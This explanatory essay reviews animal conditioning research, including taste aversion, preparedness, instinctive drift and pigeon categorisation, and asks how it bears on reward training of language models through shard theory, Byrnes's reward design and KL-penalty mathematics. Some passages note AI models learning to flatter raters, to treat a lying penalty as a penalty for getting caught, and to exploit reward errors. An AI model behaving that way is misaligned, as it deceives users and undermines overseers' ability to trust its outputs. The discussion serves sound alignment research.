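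Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. One reviewer objected that nobody knew how x-rays worked as a punishment, and Garcia remarked that the reviewer seemed to assume everyone knew how shock worked. His team repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste and got a similar result. Shock made rats avoid pellets of a particular size, and illness made them avoid pellets with a particular taste.

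A better complaint was that neither experiment had control groups. Shock might make a rat nervous of lights and noises for a while, and illness might make it wary of tastes, even if the rat had not linked any cue to the shock or illness. Miller and Domjan demonstrated both effects in 1981. Rats avoided an unfamiliar light or noise if they had been shocked immediately before the test, but not if they had been shocked five minutes earlier. They drank less of an unfamiliar saccharin solution 35 minutes after a lithium injection, but not six hours after one.

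Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment to rule out these short-lived effects. On the first day, each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and then received either a shock or lithium to make it ill. On the second day, it received the other treatment. Every trained rat had therefore experienced both shock and illness, but only one of them had followed its cue. When tested on day six, rats almost completely stopped drinking if the light had come before shock or the taste before illness. Rats trained with the other two combinations showed no sign of learning.

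Measuring only how much rats drink can miss associations that they show in other ways. Miller later recorded a wider range of behaviour. A noise that had preceded shock made rats freeze, and a taste that had preceded illness made them gape, shake their heads and wipe their chins. Rats given noise before illness or a taste before shock did none of this, so the limit seems to be on what they learned, not just on how they could show it.

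Adult rats have also eaten many meals, and may have learned from them that tastes predict how their stomachs will feel. To test this explanation, Gemberling and Domjan trained one-day-old pups. Pups that young can't see or hear, so they used the texture of a cardboard floor instead of light and noise. Illness gave the pups an aversion to saccharin but not to cardboard, and shock gave them an aversion to cardboard but not to saccharin. Domjan thinks a strong genetic basis is the most plausible explanation, although experience before birth could in principle account for the result.

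Adult rats can learn to avoid a taste when illness follows four to six hours later, a delay over which nobody has found other kinds of conditioning. The one-day-old pups learned only if the lithium followed the taste at once, and a gap of 30 minutes was too long. Since the pups were as selective as adults but could not learn across a delay, these two unusual features of taste aversion are separate abilities.

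These findings rest on fewer experiments than their prominence in textbooks suggests. Researchers have published about three thousand reports on taste aversion, but Domjan counts fewer than a dozen on the crossed comparison, about half of them from his own group. Those few experiments were well controlled, however, and each found a large effect.

### Light for food and tone for danger

A crossover like the one in taste aversion also appears with ordinary lights, tones, food and shocks, so it isn't limited to learning about poison. *Hedonics and the "Selective Associations" Biological Constraint on Learning* (Weiss and Panlilio, 2015) describes an experiment that Foree and LoLordo published in 1973. Hungry pigeons learned to press a foot treadle during five-second periods in which a red light and a 440-hertz tone came on together. Pressing produced grain for one group and prevented a shock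 for the other. When Foree and LoLordo presented the light and the tone separately, the birds that had worked for grain pressed often during the light and very little during the tone, while those that had worked to avoid shock pressed more during the tone.

The same thing happens when food or shock follows the light and tone whatever the birds do. In *Stimulus-reinforcer interactions in Pavlovian conditioning of pigeons*, Shapiro, Jacobs and LoLordo found that the tone reliably made pigeons raise their heads and prance when shock followed, and the red light made them peck when food followed. Schindler and Weiss found the same pattern in rats in 1982, and later work found it with cocaine in place of food.

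Weiss and Panlilio doubt that food and shock as such determine whether animals rely mainly on the light or the tone. In these experiments, food made the light-and-tone periods the best part of the session and shock made them the worst, so the type of outcome always went together with how good or bad the situation was for the animal. To separate these factors, Weiss and his colleagues trained two groups on the same shock-avoidance schedule while the light and tone were on, and varied only what happened while they were off. The animals relied mainly on the tone if the light-and-tone periods were worse than the rest of the session, and mainly on the light if those periods were better.

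Jacobs and LoLordo found that rats learned to use a noise coming on as a warning of shock and a light coming on as a signal of safety from the same shock, but not the reverse. To predict which cue an animal will use, a trainer therefore needs to know how the animal's situation compares with the alternative, as well as what the physical reward is.

Prior training can also overcome this bias, so the word "constraint" overstates its strength. Weiss and colleagues first trained animals with the disadvantaged cue alone, then added the favoured one. The disadvantaged cue continued to control the animals' behaviour, because what they had already learned blocked learning about the favoured cue.

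### Preparedness and the charge of circularity

In 1970, Martin Seligman defined an animal's preparedness for an association by the amount of input, such as the number of pairings, it needs before it reliably shows learning. An association is prepared if one or a few pairings are enough, unprepared if it takes many, and contraprepared if the animal hardly learns it even after very many. These categories are regions on a continuum, and most laboratory conditioning falls in the middle.

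If "prepared" means "quickly learned", it is circular to say that rats quickly learn to avoid a taste that made them ill because they are prepared to. The usual explanation is evolution. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* treats prepared learning as evolved tuning of a general learning mechanism, on the grounds that tastes in nature predict illness better than lights and sounds do. That is plausible, but people proposed it after seeing the rats' behaviour, and a resourceful biologist could have devised an evolutionary explanation for the opposite result.

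Dunlap and Stephens avoided the problem in 2014 by controlling the evolutionary history themselves. They bred populations of fruit flies for 40 generations in environments where either a colour or an odour could signal quinine, which tastes bitter to flies. They set how reliable each signal would be in each population, and predicted that the flies would become better at learning the reliable one. Flies whose ancestors had met reliable odours and unreliable colours became more sensitive to the pairing of odour with quinine and less sensitive to the pairing of colour with quinine. The review *Origins of Knowledge* cites the experiments as support for the view that the reliability of past associations shapes what a species learns easily. The experiments can't show that rats evolved taste aversion this way, but they do show that selection can produce a prepared association and that researchers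 can predict which one.

Cook and Mineka published the best-known experiment on primates in 1990. They used laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that had never seen a snake. Some watched edited videotapes in which another monkey seemed terrified of a toy snake and calm near artificial flowers. Others watched tapes in which the same terror seemed to be a reaction to the flowers, and the monkey seemed calm near the snake. The first group became afraid of snakes, while the second became afraid of neither snakes nor flowers.

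Cook and Mineka tested whether snakes were simply more striking than flowers by using the videotaped snakes and flowers as signals in a task with food as the reward. Monkeys learned about equally fast with either, and the difference appeared only when they were learning fear. The monkeys had no history with snakes, so their own experience can't explain the difference either.

The evidence on people is weaker. In 1971 Seligman used preparedness to explain why far more people have phobias of snakes, spiders or heights than of hammers or electrical outlets, even though hammers and outlets injure people more often in modern life. He expected prepared fears to form quickly, outlast the danger and resist argument. From the mid-1970s, Arne Öhman and colleagues tested this by showing volunteers pictures followed by shocks. After the shocks stopped, bodily signs of fear persisted for pictures of snakes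 and spiders but soon faded for pictures of flowers and mushrooms.

Other laboratories had trouble repeating this. In a 2016 review of the field, Richard McNally judged the evidence mixed and found that the persistence of fear, the central prediction, had replicated inconsistently. The most dependable, though more modest, result was that people seem better at telling which pictures predict shock when the pictures show things like snakes. Graham Davey had argued in 1995 that people may just expect bad things to follow snakes, because of what they already know and what their culture has told them. The rat evidence is more convincing, in large part because one-day-old pups don't have the decades of such knowledge that volunteers bring to the laboratory.

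Preparedness is also difficult to treat as one quantity because its features don't always occur together. Seligman's account combines fast learning, persistence and resistance to argument, and taste aversion is supposed to show tolerance of delay as well. But the pups learned selectively and couldn't tolerate a delay, and the human experiments found selective learning without dependable persistence, so an association that an animal learns quickly may not last.

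### Behaviour that reward hardly strengthens

The experiments on taste and fear varied the cue, while Sara Shettleworth varied the behaviour. In work published in 1975, she gave hungry golden hamsters food for doing one of several things that hamsters do anyway. Digging, rearing up on the hind legs and scrabbling at the walls soon increased, as did pressing a bar. Face washing, scratching with a hind leg and scent marking showed little or no change.

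Shettleworth's earlier hamsters had been hungry and in an unfamiliar enclosure, both of which make hamsters wash less. In *Reinforcement and the organization of behavior in golden hamsters*, Shettleworth (1978) therefore tried again with well-fed hamsters in their own cages. The reward was a sunflower seed or a strip of paper for their nests. At first, a hamster received one reward for each second it spent on the chosen behaviour. The required time then increased for animals that were earning many rewards.

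The pattern was the same whether the reward was seeds or nest paper. Hamsters that had to rear or scrabble for seeds routinely collected 90 or more in a 20-minute session, while face washing rose only slightly and slowly when seeds were the reward. With nest paper, hamsters that had to rear or scrabble generally collected 50 or more strips a session. Those that had to wash their faces averaged fewer than five, although the same animals had taken 20 to 30 when the paper was free.

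Face washing doesn't seem to have responded poorly to reward just because hamsters rarely did it. In the seed experiment, they washed about as much as they scrabbled before training. In the nest-paper experiment, Shettleworth sprayed five hamsters with a fine mist of water, which made them wash as much as other hamsters had reared or scrabbled before training. Rewarding them with paper still produced no overall increase in washing. However, two of the five began to wash in short bursts and collect more strips, so she did not conclude that nest paper can't reward face washing.

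Hamsters that earned seeds by washing washed for less and less time at a stretch, and the bursts remained short on the first day after the seeds stopped. A hamster that had learned nothing would have gone back to washing for as long as it used to. Shettleworth suggests that the hamsters had in fact connected washing with food, and that they stopped washing early because starting to wash made them expect a seed. If she is right, the reward taught them that washing brings food but did not make them wash more. She allows that washing may also be hard to associate with food.

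Consequences can still affect face washing. In her related work on punishment, face washing and scrabbling were both more affected than rearing, a different grouping from the one that food produces. The effect of food also varies among grooming movements. Annable and Wearden (1979), in *Grooming movements as operants in the rat*, found that food increased paw washing and body washing in rats but not face washing. Reasoning that grooming has nothing to do with finding food would have correctly predicted only the face washing result.

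Pigeons similarly struggle to learn to peck to avoid shock, though they readily peck a lit key for food. *A Failure To Transfer Control Of Keypecking From Food Reinforcement To Escape* (1973) reports an experiment with three pigeons that already pecked for food. When pecks instead prevented or ended shocks, the birds had essentially stopped pecking by the sixth session. They then had 24 more sessions with food, but when the shocks returned, they stopped pecking by the fourth session.

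These birds knew how to peck, had a strong reason to, and had already done it thousands of times for another reward. They seem to have lacked any tendency to peck more when pecking kept them safe. *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance But Not By* (1973) reports an even odder result. One key colour signalled food and another signalled shock, and a peck cancelled whichever was due. The pigeons lost the food by pecking at its colour, and received the shock because they didn't peck at the other.

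Pigeons seem to peck at a light that predicts food, more or less regardless of what the pecks achieve. Herrnstein and Loveland (1972), in *Food-avoidance in hungry pigeons, and other perplexities*, put 23 pigeons through a range of procedures, including one in which pecking prevented food, and concluded that food reward did not appear essential for pigeons to start or keep pecking. A psychologist who saw pigeons peck only in the ordinary arrangement, where pecks produce food, could easily credit the reward for behaviour that the light was causing.

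With special shaping and carefully adjusted shocks, other researchers did get pigeons to peck to avoid shock, but even after long training three of their four birds avoided less than 90% of the shocks. One explanation is that a shocked pigeon throws its head up and can't peck while doing that. Pressing a foot treadle avoids this conflict, and pigeons will do it for food or for safety.

### Trained behaviour that drifts

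Keller and Marian Breland studied under B. F. Skinner, the leading figure in research on reward training, and then set up a business training animals for fairs, shop displays and television. By 1961 they had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. Most of the training succeeded, but they were interested in failures that occurred after an animal had already learned what to do.

One raccoon had to put coins in a metal box for food. It quickly learned to pick up a single coin, but it had trouble letting go, and would rub the coin against the inside of the box, pull it out again and clutch it for several seconds. When the Brelands required two coins, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. This behaviour got worse with time, even though it earned no food.

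Pigs did something similar with large wooden coins. At first a pig would eagerly carry each coin to a bank and run back for the next. Over weeks or months it began to drop the coins on the way, root them along the ground with its snout and toss them in the air, until it needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. The Brelands thought the pig might not be hungry enough, so they made it hungrier. The rooting grew stronger, until the pig was working too slowly to get enough to eat. This happened with pig after pig.

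Chickens had to peck small plastic capsules off a slide towards the customer. About a fifth of the chickens began dragging the capsules into the cage and hammering them on the floor, and some pulled in over half the capsules they received. The Brelands noticed that almost none did this while a trainer was placing the capsules by hand; the problem began when the capsules rolled down the slide.

Breland and Breland called this instinctive drift, writing that "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior". Raccoons rub and wash prey such as crayfish, pigs root for food, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects. In each case, the animal shifted from the behaviour that had earned it food towards what its species instinctively does with food. The instinctive behaviour took more effort and delayed the meal, and reward should have eliminated it for either reason.

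This evidence is much weaker than that from the experiments with rats. The Brelands picked their examples from a large number of commercial failures, had no comparison groups and gave only rough frequencies. Most of the chickens never drifted. But it is hard to explain by chance why the problem recurred in pigs and why hunger made it worse.

Weiss and Panlilio report a later explanation that doesn't assume learning failed. A raccoon that gets food after handling a coin learns that depositing coins brings food, but it also learns to associate coins with food and starts treating the coin as it would treat food. Each meal strengthens both tendencies. This would explain why the rubbing increased with practice, and why hunger, which strengthens food-related behaviour, increased the rooting. The pigeons that pecked at a light signalling food behaved similarly. In both cases the reward was teaching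 the animal something the trainers hadn't taken into account.

### Pigeons that sort pictures

Reward can also teach animals distinctions that their evolution could not have prepared them for. In 1976 Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable reported that pigeons rewarded with food could learn to peck at photographs that contained a tree, water or a particular person. The photographs varied widely in angle, distance and lighting, and the birds also sorted photographs they had never seen. In 1995 Watanabe, Sakamoto and Wakita trained pigeons to tell paintings by Monet from paintings by Picasso. The birds also sorted new paintings by the two artists, and they grouped Cézanne and Renoir with Monet, and Braque and Matisse with Picasso.

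Researchers dispute what the pigeons had learned. The birds could have memorised each training picture, since Vaughan and Greene showed in 1984 that pigeons can learn which of 320 photographs earn food even when the division is arbitrary. Memory alone can't explain their success with new pictures, but a pigeon could respond to a new picture as it would to the most similar one it remembers, without having a concept of a tree.

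Alternatively, a pigeon could rely on a few surface features that happen to go with the category. In 1999, Troje, Huber and colleagues taught pigeons to sort photographs of human faces by sex, and altered the images so that the sexes differed only in shape or only in surface colouring and shading. The pigeons did well with the surface information and poorly with shape, so they were probably not using the rule a person would describe for telling men from women.

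It is hard to say what more a pigeon would have to do to show that it had the category itself. People also recognise trees by their features, and a large enough set of leaf textures, branching shapes and colours would sort nearly all photographs as a person does. Experimenters can find out which features the bird uses, and when those features lead to mistakes, only by changing one thing at a time. When Watanabe and colleagues turned the paintings upside down, their pigeons got worse at recognising Monets but not Picassos. The researchers suggest that the birds had been using the objects in Monet's pictures, which look wrong when inverted, and something other than the objects in Picasso's. If so, the birds had learned the two halves of a single food-rewarded distinction in different ways.

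## Whether the animal findings apply to artificial networks

A rat that avoids a taste after one illness and an assistant that learns to flatter its raters have little in common physically. Whether evidence about one bears on the other depends on how brains come by their values. The people who have argued hardest for the comparison start from humans, whose values developers would like a network to share. Their argument has four premises:

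1. Most circuits in the brain start out roughly random at the local level and learn their contents from experience.
2. Fairly simple innate reward circuits train them.
3. The values that result are regular enough to study.
4. Artificial networks learn in a way that is similar where it matters.

If all four are true, human lives are evidence about which rewards lead to which values. If the genome specified our values directly, we could learn little from people's childhoods about what reward can instil.

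### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published the fullest version of this argument in 2022, under the name shard theory. The host of the podcast AXRP, introducing Pope in 2023, described shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who drinks some juice. Innate circuits respond to the sugar with reward, which strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those that made the baby reach for a pouch in plain view. As the baby learns to predict its surroundings, reward can also strengthen computations that use those predictions, such as those that make it crawl to where it expects juice to be. By this stage the shard responds to the baby's concept of juice. When several shards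 are active, each increases the chance of the kinds of plans that led to it being strengthened in the past.

The theory predicts that reward mostly produces values about things the learner already had a concept of, and was thinking about, when the reward came. It also predicts that learners seldom come to value reward itself. It implies that the order of experiences matters. For example, someone who already cares about health may avoid the sweet shop and so never develop a strong liking for sweets.

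Steven Byrnes gives an example in *Reward Function Design* that fits the prediction about reward. Many people refuse an addictive drug that their reward circuits would score highly, and some opioid users take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. But those people have heard about addiction or experienced it. In a 1950s experiment, rats that could stimulate their own reward pathways by pressing a lever did so to exhaustion and ignored food. Whether a learner pursues reward may depend on whether it has found a way to get it directly.

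For language models, much of this already follows from the policy gradient, which strengthens the computations that produced a rewarded answer. Shard theory adds the claim that human development is an example of the same process.

### What a genome can reach

Turner defended the second premise in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) by comparing the genome to an engineer. Suppose an engineer wants an AI system to value trees, and the system will learn roughly the human concept of a tree. She could write a reward that counts the trees in the system's model of the world, but she would have to write it before training, when nobody knows which part of the network will represent trees, or how.

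The same difficulty applies to the genome and a learned concept such as death. The genome is set before a person learns anything, and the concept probably won't form at a predictable place in the brain, so the genome can't specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, someone thinks about death. The same is true of thoughts about family, cheating on a partner or another person's status. The genome can specify circuits connected to the senses, because sensory nerves arrive at predictable places. A circuit connected to the retina could detect something like a cute face and release reward.

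The prepared associations found in animals fit this argument fairly well, because tastes, nausea, pain and the sight of a snake all arrive through the senses. But rat pups learn to link taste to illness and texture to shock at one day old, which suggests they inherit a tendency to learn some pairings and not others, as well as a list of rewards. So "fairly simple" in the second premise can't mean very simple.

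The genome might find a concept by its location if most brains stored it in about the same place relative to other concepts. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual location for thoughts about people would miss those thoughts in their brains, yet they care about other people too. The genome might also store a few crude examples and connect a circuit to whichever neurons respond to them most strongly. Turner allows that evolution might have found a workaround of this kind. His estimate of the probability that the genome reaches several interesting mental events rose from 4% to 8% after a conversation with another researcher, and later fell to 3%. These are one person's guesses, and no experiment supports them.

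Commenters raised a better objection, that the genome might influence learned concepts through older brain circuits without locating those concepts. Evolution built circuits for fear, hunger and pain long before it built the cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting the bodily signals those circuits produce. Thinking about a dangerous person with a weapon can set off the old fear response. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that these circuits give the genome meaningful access to abstract concepts.

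### Heritable values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. Genomes build hearts and retinas without access to a finished one, so finding it hard to imagine how a genome could specify a fear of death doesn't show that it can't.

Miller's main evidence was heritability, the share of variation between people that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits found an average heritability of 49% and typically a negligible effect from growing up in the same family. Political values are about 40% heritable, and studies have found that moral and religious attitudes are heritable too.

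These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that values come entirely from upbringing, but they are weak evidence about how genes affect values. Mathematical ability is heritable, although humans did not evolve specifically to do algebra. Conversely, genes specify the growth of two legs in great detail, but the heritability of leg number is close to zero because nearly everyone has those genes and the differences come mostly from accidents.

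Byrnes suggested that genes influence values through the reward circuits. On this view, people with similar circuits find similar ideas and ways of life satisfying, and adults have had longer to come across them, which would explain why heritability tends to rise with age. Pope guessed that genes account for about half the variation in values and said that shard theory concerned how they do so.

Twin studies are only weak evidence against instilling values in networks by reward. In these studies, children who grow up together resemble each other less than we would expect if parents' rewards instilled values the way raters' rewards are supposed to. But parents can't set the reward circuits that determine how much praise matters to a child, whereas a developer sets a network's reward directly. For the same reason, successful parenting is only weak evidence in favour.

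### Learning that is not conditioning

Critics from psychology and neuroscience accept that conditioned behaviour depends heavily on context, but they think shard theory pays too little attention to other influences on behaviour. For example, a dieter may reach for a juice pouch, then stop because of a plan she made last week. Her past rewards draw her attention to the pouch, but her goals also direct her attention. She probably learned most of the concepts in her long-term plans from other people, either by imitating them or by being told. Species also matters, since a dog given a child's experiences would not grow up with a child's values.

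Pope and Turner's shard theory can account for planning, because a shard for health can compete with a shard for sweets over which plan to follow. It explains less about values that people adopt ready-made from others. This gap matters for language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human text about values before any reward-based training.

In his lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning and Animal Learning*, Chris Watkins, who devised the basic reinforcement learning algorithm Q-learning, questions whether reinforcement learning adequately explains how animals learn. He points out that the behaviour an animal ends up with is often innate, and asks whether instinctive drift is an exception or something fundamental. If it is fundamental, reward often brings out behaviour that evolution had already prepared, and we can learn less about reward from watching the animal than it seems.

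### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Byrnes agrees that the cortex learns from scratch, but he thinks the circuits that train it are intricate. As an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies rewards and innate reactions. The steering subsystem has its own crude senses but no concept of, say, an admired colleague, yet people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of one.

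Byrnes proposes that learned predictors connect the two subsystems. Each predictor, which he calls a Thought Assessor, takes inputs from the learning subsystem and learns to predict one innate reaction, such as goosebumps, crying or fleeing. Learning preserves the connections that improve the prediction and weakens the rest. Eventually the thought of a colleague's contempt can activate a predictor that first responded to simpler social threats, and the steering subsystem reacts to the prediction.

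There is decent evidence that reward circuits are complicated. A 2023 study of mice found a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of their learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches a song remembered from a tutor, and these error signals stop when the bird sings to a mate. None of this tests the Thought Assessors, and the Asterisk essay says the theory's details are far from validated.

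Byrnes uses spiders to show what the predictors would add. The genome can build a circuit that punishes the sight of a big spider, but it can't directly detect a belief that one is hiding nearby. Suppose that seeing a spider has a learned value of −1, and that the belief gets −0.8 because it resembles the sight. If the belief itself never brings punishment, an error-correcting learner with a learning rate of 0.3 moves its value to −0.56 after one occasion and to about −0.02 after ten. The learner would feel safe as soon as it closed its eyes. If a predictor instead makes the reward circuit respond to the belief with −0.8, there is no error to correct and the fear lasts. (The predictor also learns, so something has to stop it from unlearning the resemblance in turn. This part of the theory is still a sketch.)

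Human social drives, on this view, also respond to thoughts. Someone who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment gets the reward then, even if they are alone. By contrast, nearly all the rewards in research on reinforcement learning and language models depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Byrnes calls such rewards behaviourist. A behaviourist penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, and Byrnes expects a capable enough learner to pick up "getting caught" as the concept to avoid.

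If Byrnes is right, the fourth premise fails for the values that people most want to copy. Human decency would be evidence that some reward function can produce decency, but not that ratings of finished answers can. Byrnes concludes that researchers need to deliberately design reward functions that do. The nearest equivalent to a social drive would be a reward computed partly from the network's own activations. He is mainly concerned with future systems that use brain-like algorithms, but he thinks his argument about lying also applies to language models that get most of their competence from reinforcement learning.

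### Evolution as pretraining

The animal experiments suggest another comparison between brains and networks, in which pretraining (learning to predict text) may correspond to evolution, and reward training to conditioning. Evolution gave rats a readiness to link taste with illness before any experimenter rewarded or punished them. Similarly, pretraining gives a base model its concepts and habits before any rater scores an answer.

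| In animals | Counterpart in shard theory | Counterpart in the rival mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Developers' choice of architecture and training method | Pretraining |
| Learning to predict the world | Pretraining | None |
| Conditioning | Reward training | Reward training |

Pretraining isn't exactly like either early learning or evolution. It adjusts the same parameters that reward training later adjusts, much as a child's early learning changes the same brain that later learning changes. Evolution can't set synapses this way. A human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, which is too few to specify the strength of each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses. But for predicting what reward will do, the important fact may be that something other than reward has already made some associations easy to learn, and the comparison with evolution captures this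 well.

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated evolution and learning together. In each generation, they briefly trained a population of small networks by gradient descent, then scored them. They started the next generation from the weights the best scorers had before training, with random noise added. Selection therefore favoured networks that could learn the task, whether or not they could already do it.

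In one task, which used policy-gradient training, a network had to balance a pole by pushing a platform left or right. After 2,000 generations, the evolved network kept the pole up for an average of 5.3 time steps, no better than an untrained network's 6.9. Networks trained in the ordinary way reached the maximum of 1,000. However, in randomly sampled situations, the evolved network chose the same direction as these successful networks more often than chance.

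In the other task, networks used supervised learning to learn the attributes of items, for example that a canary can fly and sing. Evolution again produced no visible skill, but it made the task much quicker to learn. An unevolved network needed 1,597 passes through the data, while one evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Ordinary networks learned broad categories such as plants and animals before narrower ones, but the most evolved networks showed no such order.

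This shows that a starting point can give a network a large head start that isn't visible in its performance. It doesn't show preparedness, because Midler and Pan Vazquez evolved and tested their networks on the same task and did not check, as the experimenters who bred fruit flies did, whether some associations had become easier to learn than others. They also measured the gain in speed only under supervised learning, so it may not carry over to reward-based training.

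Selection may not explain the whole gain, because larger starting weights can by themselves speed up learning in small networks and blur its stages. The starting weights initially lay between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, noise alone would move a typical weight by about 0.6. A line of networks that mutated without selection would separate the effect of selection from that of larger weights, but the paper's comparisons don't include one.

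The simulation is also an imperfect model of language models because its evolution rewarded the ability to learn later, whereas pretraining rewards predicting text. Any readiness to learn honesty or flattery in a base model is a by-product of learning to predict text, so it may not suit the training that follows.

### Differences that change the predictions

The taste-and-illness experiments depended on two different kinds of outcome, illness and electric shock. In an artificial network, every reward reaches the policy gradient as a single number, which has only a size and a sign. A network may well learn some concepts faster than others, but the kind of reward can't be the reason. Preparedness in a network would therefore have to link cues with behaviours. For example, a base model might readily learn to apologise when a user sounds angry, but be slow to learn to check its sources in response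 to the same cue. That difference would come from the model's training text.

Pretraining on human language also changes the inaccessibility problem. Turner's engineer had to write her reward before the network had learned anything, and the genome is in effect under the same constraint. Developers usually write their reward after pretraining, when the model may already have a usable concept of honesty. They can look for that concept with a probe or invoke it with a written instruction, which a genome can't do. They therefore don't have to specify honesty from scratch, but they still need a reward that distinguishes it from competing concepts.

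The number of trials also matters. Laboratory animals rarely get more than a few thousand, while a network can train on millions of answers. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with the learning rate and maximum strength both set to 1, a cue with a salience of 0.001 reaches a strength of only 0.02 after 20 trials but 0.99 after 5,000. A network could therefore learn associations that would seem unlearnable in a rat.

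More trials don't help the weak cue, however, if a stronger one always accompanies it. Alongside a cue with a salience of 0.1, the weak cue ends up with about 1% of the association however long training lasts. Competition is therefore a bigger problem for networks than slow learning. Byrnes points out that long training can also fit a learner's motivations to the reward so closely that the learner exploits the reward's errors.

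### What carries over

The mechanism behind cue competition carries over to artificial networks, because they can learn by the same error-correcting rule that produces it in animals. The other findings give researchers ideas for experiments, but they don't support predictions about networks without separate evidence.

| Finding in animals | Use for networks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing and blocking | Mechanism | The shared error is exact in linear networks, and deep networks have a similar effect |
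| Selective links between cue and outcome | Question, in altered form | Reward is a single number, so any selectivity must be between cue and behaviour |
| Behaviour that reward hardly strengthens | Question | Hamsters washed their faces fairly often and still did not wash much more for food, so low coverage doesn't explain the result |
| Instinctive drift | Question | The usual explanation needs a second kind of learning, in which the coin comes to stand for food |

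Instinctive drift shows why similar behaviour isn't enough to apply an animal finding to networks. A KL penalty also pulls a trained model back towards its earlier habits, but that pull settles into a balance with the reward, whereas the raccoon's rubbing got worse with practice. If a model's old habits returned more and more strongly while the reward and the penalty stayed the same, that would be a new finding about networks, and the animal work wouldn't explain it.

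The experimental designs may transfer better than the results. To test whether a language model is prepared to link a certain cue with a certain behaviour, a researcher could adapt Garcia and Koelling's crossed design, using two cues and two behaviours and keeping the reward the same. Preparedness would require the model to learn one behaviour more readily from the first cue and the other more readily from the second. If it learned both behaviours more readily from the same cue, the result would show only that this cue was more available.

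## How earlier training limits what reward can change

Before reward training starts, a language model gives some answers far more often than others. These starting probabilities determine which answers the model samples, and therefore which can earn reward. Under a KL penalty, they also determine the training target.

### The target under a KL penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Its penalty is $\beta$ times the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers $y$ to a question $x$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the trainers want the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

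$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator isn't a probability distribution, because over all answers it adds up to some total $Z(x)$ instead of 1. Dividing it by that total gives one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective now equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the objective is highest when the KL divergence is smallest. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best $\pi$ is $\pi^*$, which multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

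When comparing two behaviours, $Z(x)$ cancels. If one earns $\Delta$ more reward than the other, training should multiply the odds between them by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$.

Suppose that, before reward-based training, an assistant volunteers that it made a mistake in only one of every million answers, and that doing so earns one point more than every other answer. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the odds of this behaviour by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, but it still appears in only 2% of answers. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds rise by a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and it appears in 99.8%. The assistant is equally likely to volunteer a mistake or not at $\beta \approx 0.072$, so a modest change in the penalty can determine whether it does so rarely or almost always.

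If two answers earn the same reward, the factor is 1 and their relative odds stay the same at any $\beta$. An assistant that starts out correcting people gently three times as often as bluntly should keep that ratio if the raters score both equally.

The formula assumes that the network can set the probabilities for each question independently. In a real network, training on one question also changes the answers to others, and the formula doesn't predict the network's answers to questions outside training.

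### Coverage and reward variance

Training can fail to reach the ideal model because it can only reward behaviour that appears in the sampled answers. This is called the problem of coverage. In the example, the assistant writes 160,000 answers, 16 for each of 10,000 training questions. The chance that it admits a mistake in at least one of them is about 15%. Most such training runs would therefore never reward admitting a mistake, even with $\beta = 0.05$, where the ideal model would do so almost every time.

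More sampling would only partly help a model learn a better behaviour that it rarely produces, because the average policy-gradient step would still be tiny. That step is $p(1-p)\Delta$, where $p$ is the probability of the better behaviour and $\Delta$ is how much more reward it earns. The variance of the reward over the model's own answers is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$. Both are close to zero when the model nearly always earns the same reward, whether good or bad.

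*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proved a general version of this. The gradient for a question is at most proportional to the standard deviation of its reward raised to the power 2/3. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100, however far the model is from the best possible reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues point out that this is likely to cause trouble when trainers want to reverse something the model already does.

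Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because imitating an example of the rare behaviour raises its log-odds in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the behaviour's probability. This factor is almost 1 when $p$ is tiny. If the behaviour starts at a probability of one in a million, and the step size and reward difference are both 1, the averaged policy gradient takes about a million steps to raise it to 50%, while supervised fine-tuning takes about 15.

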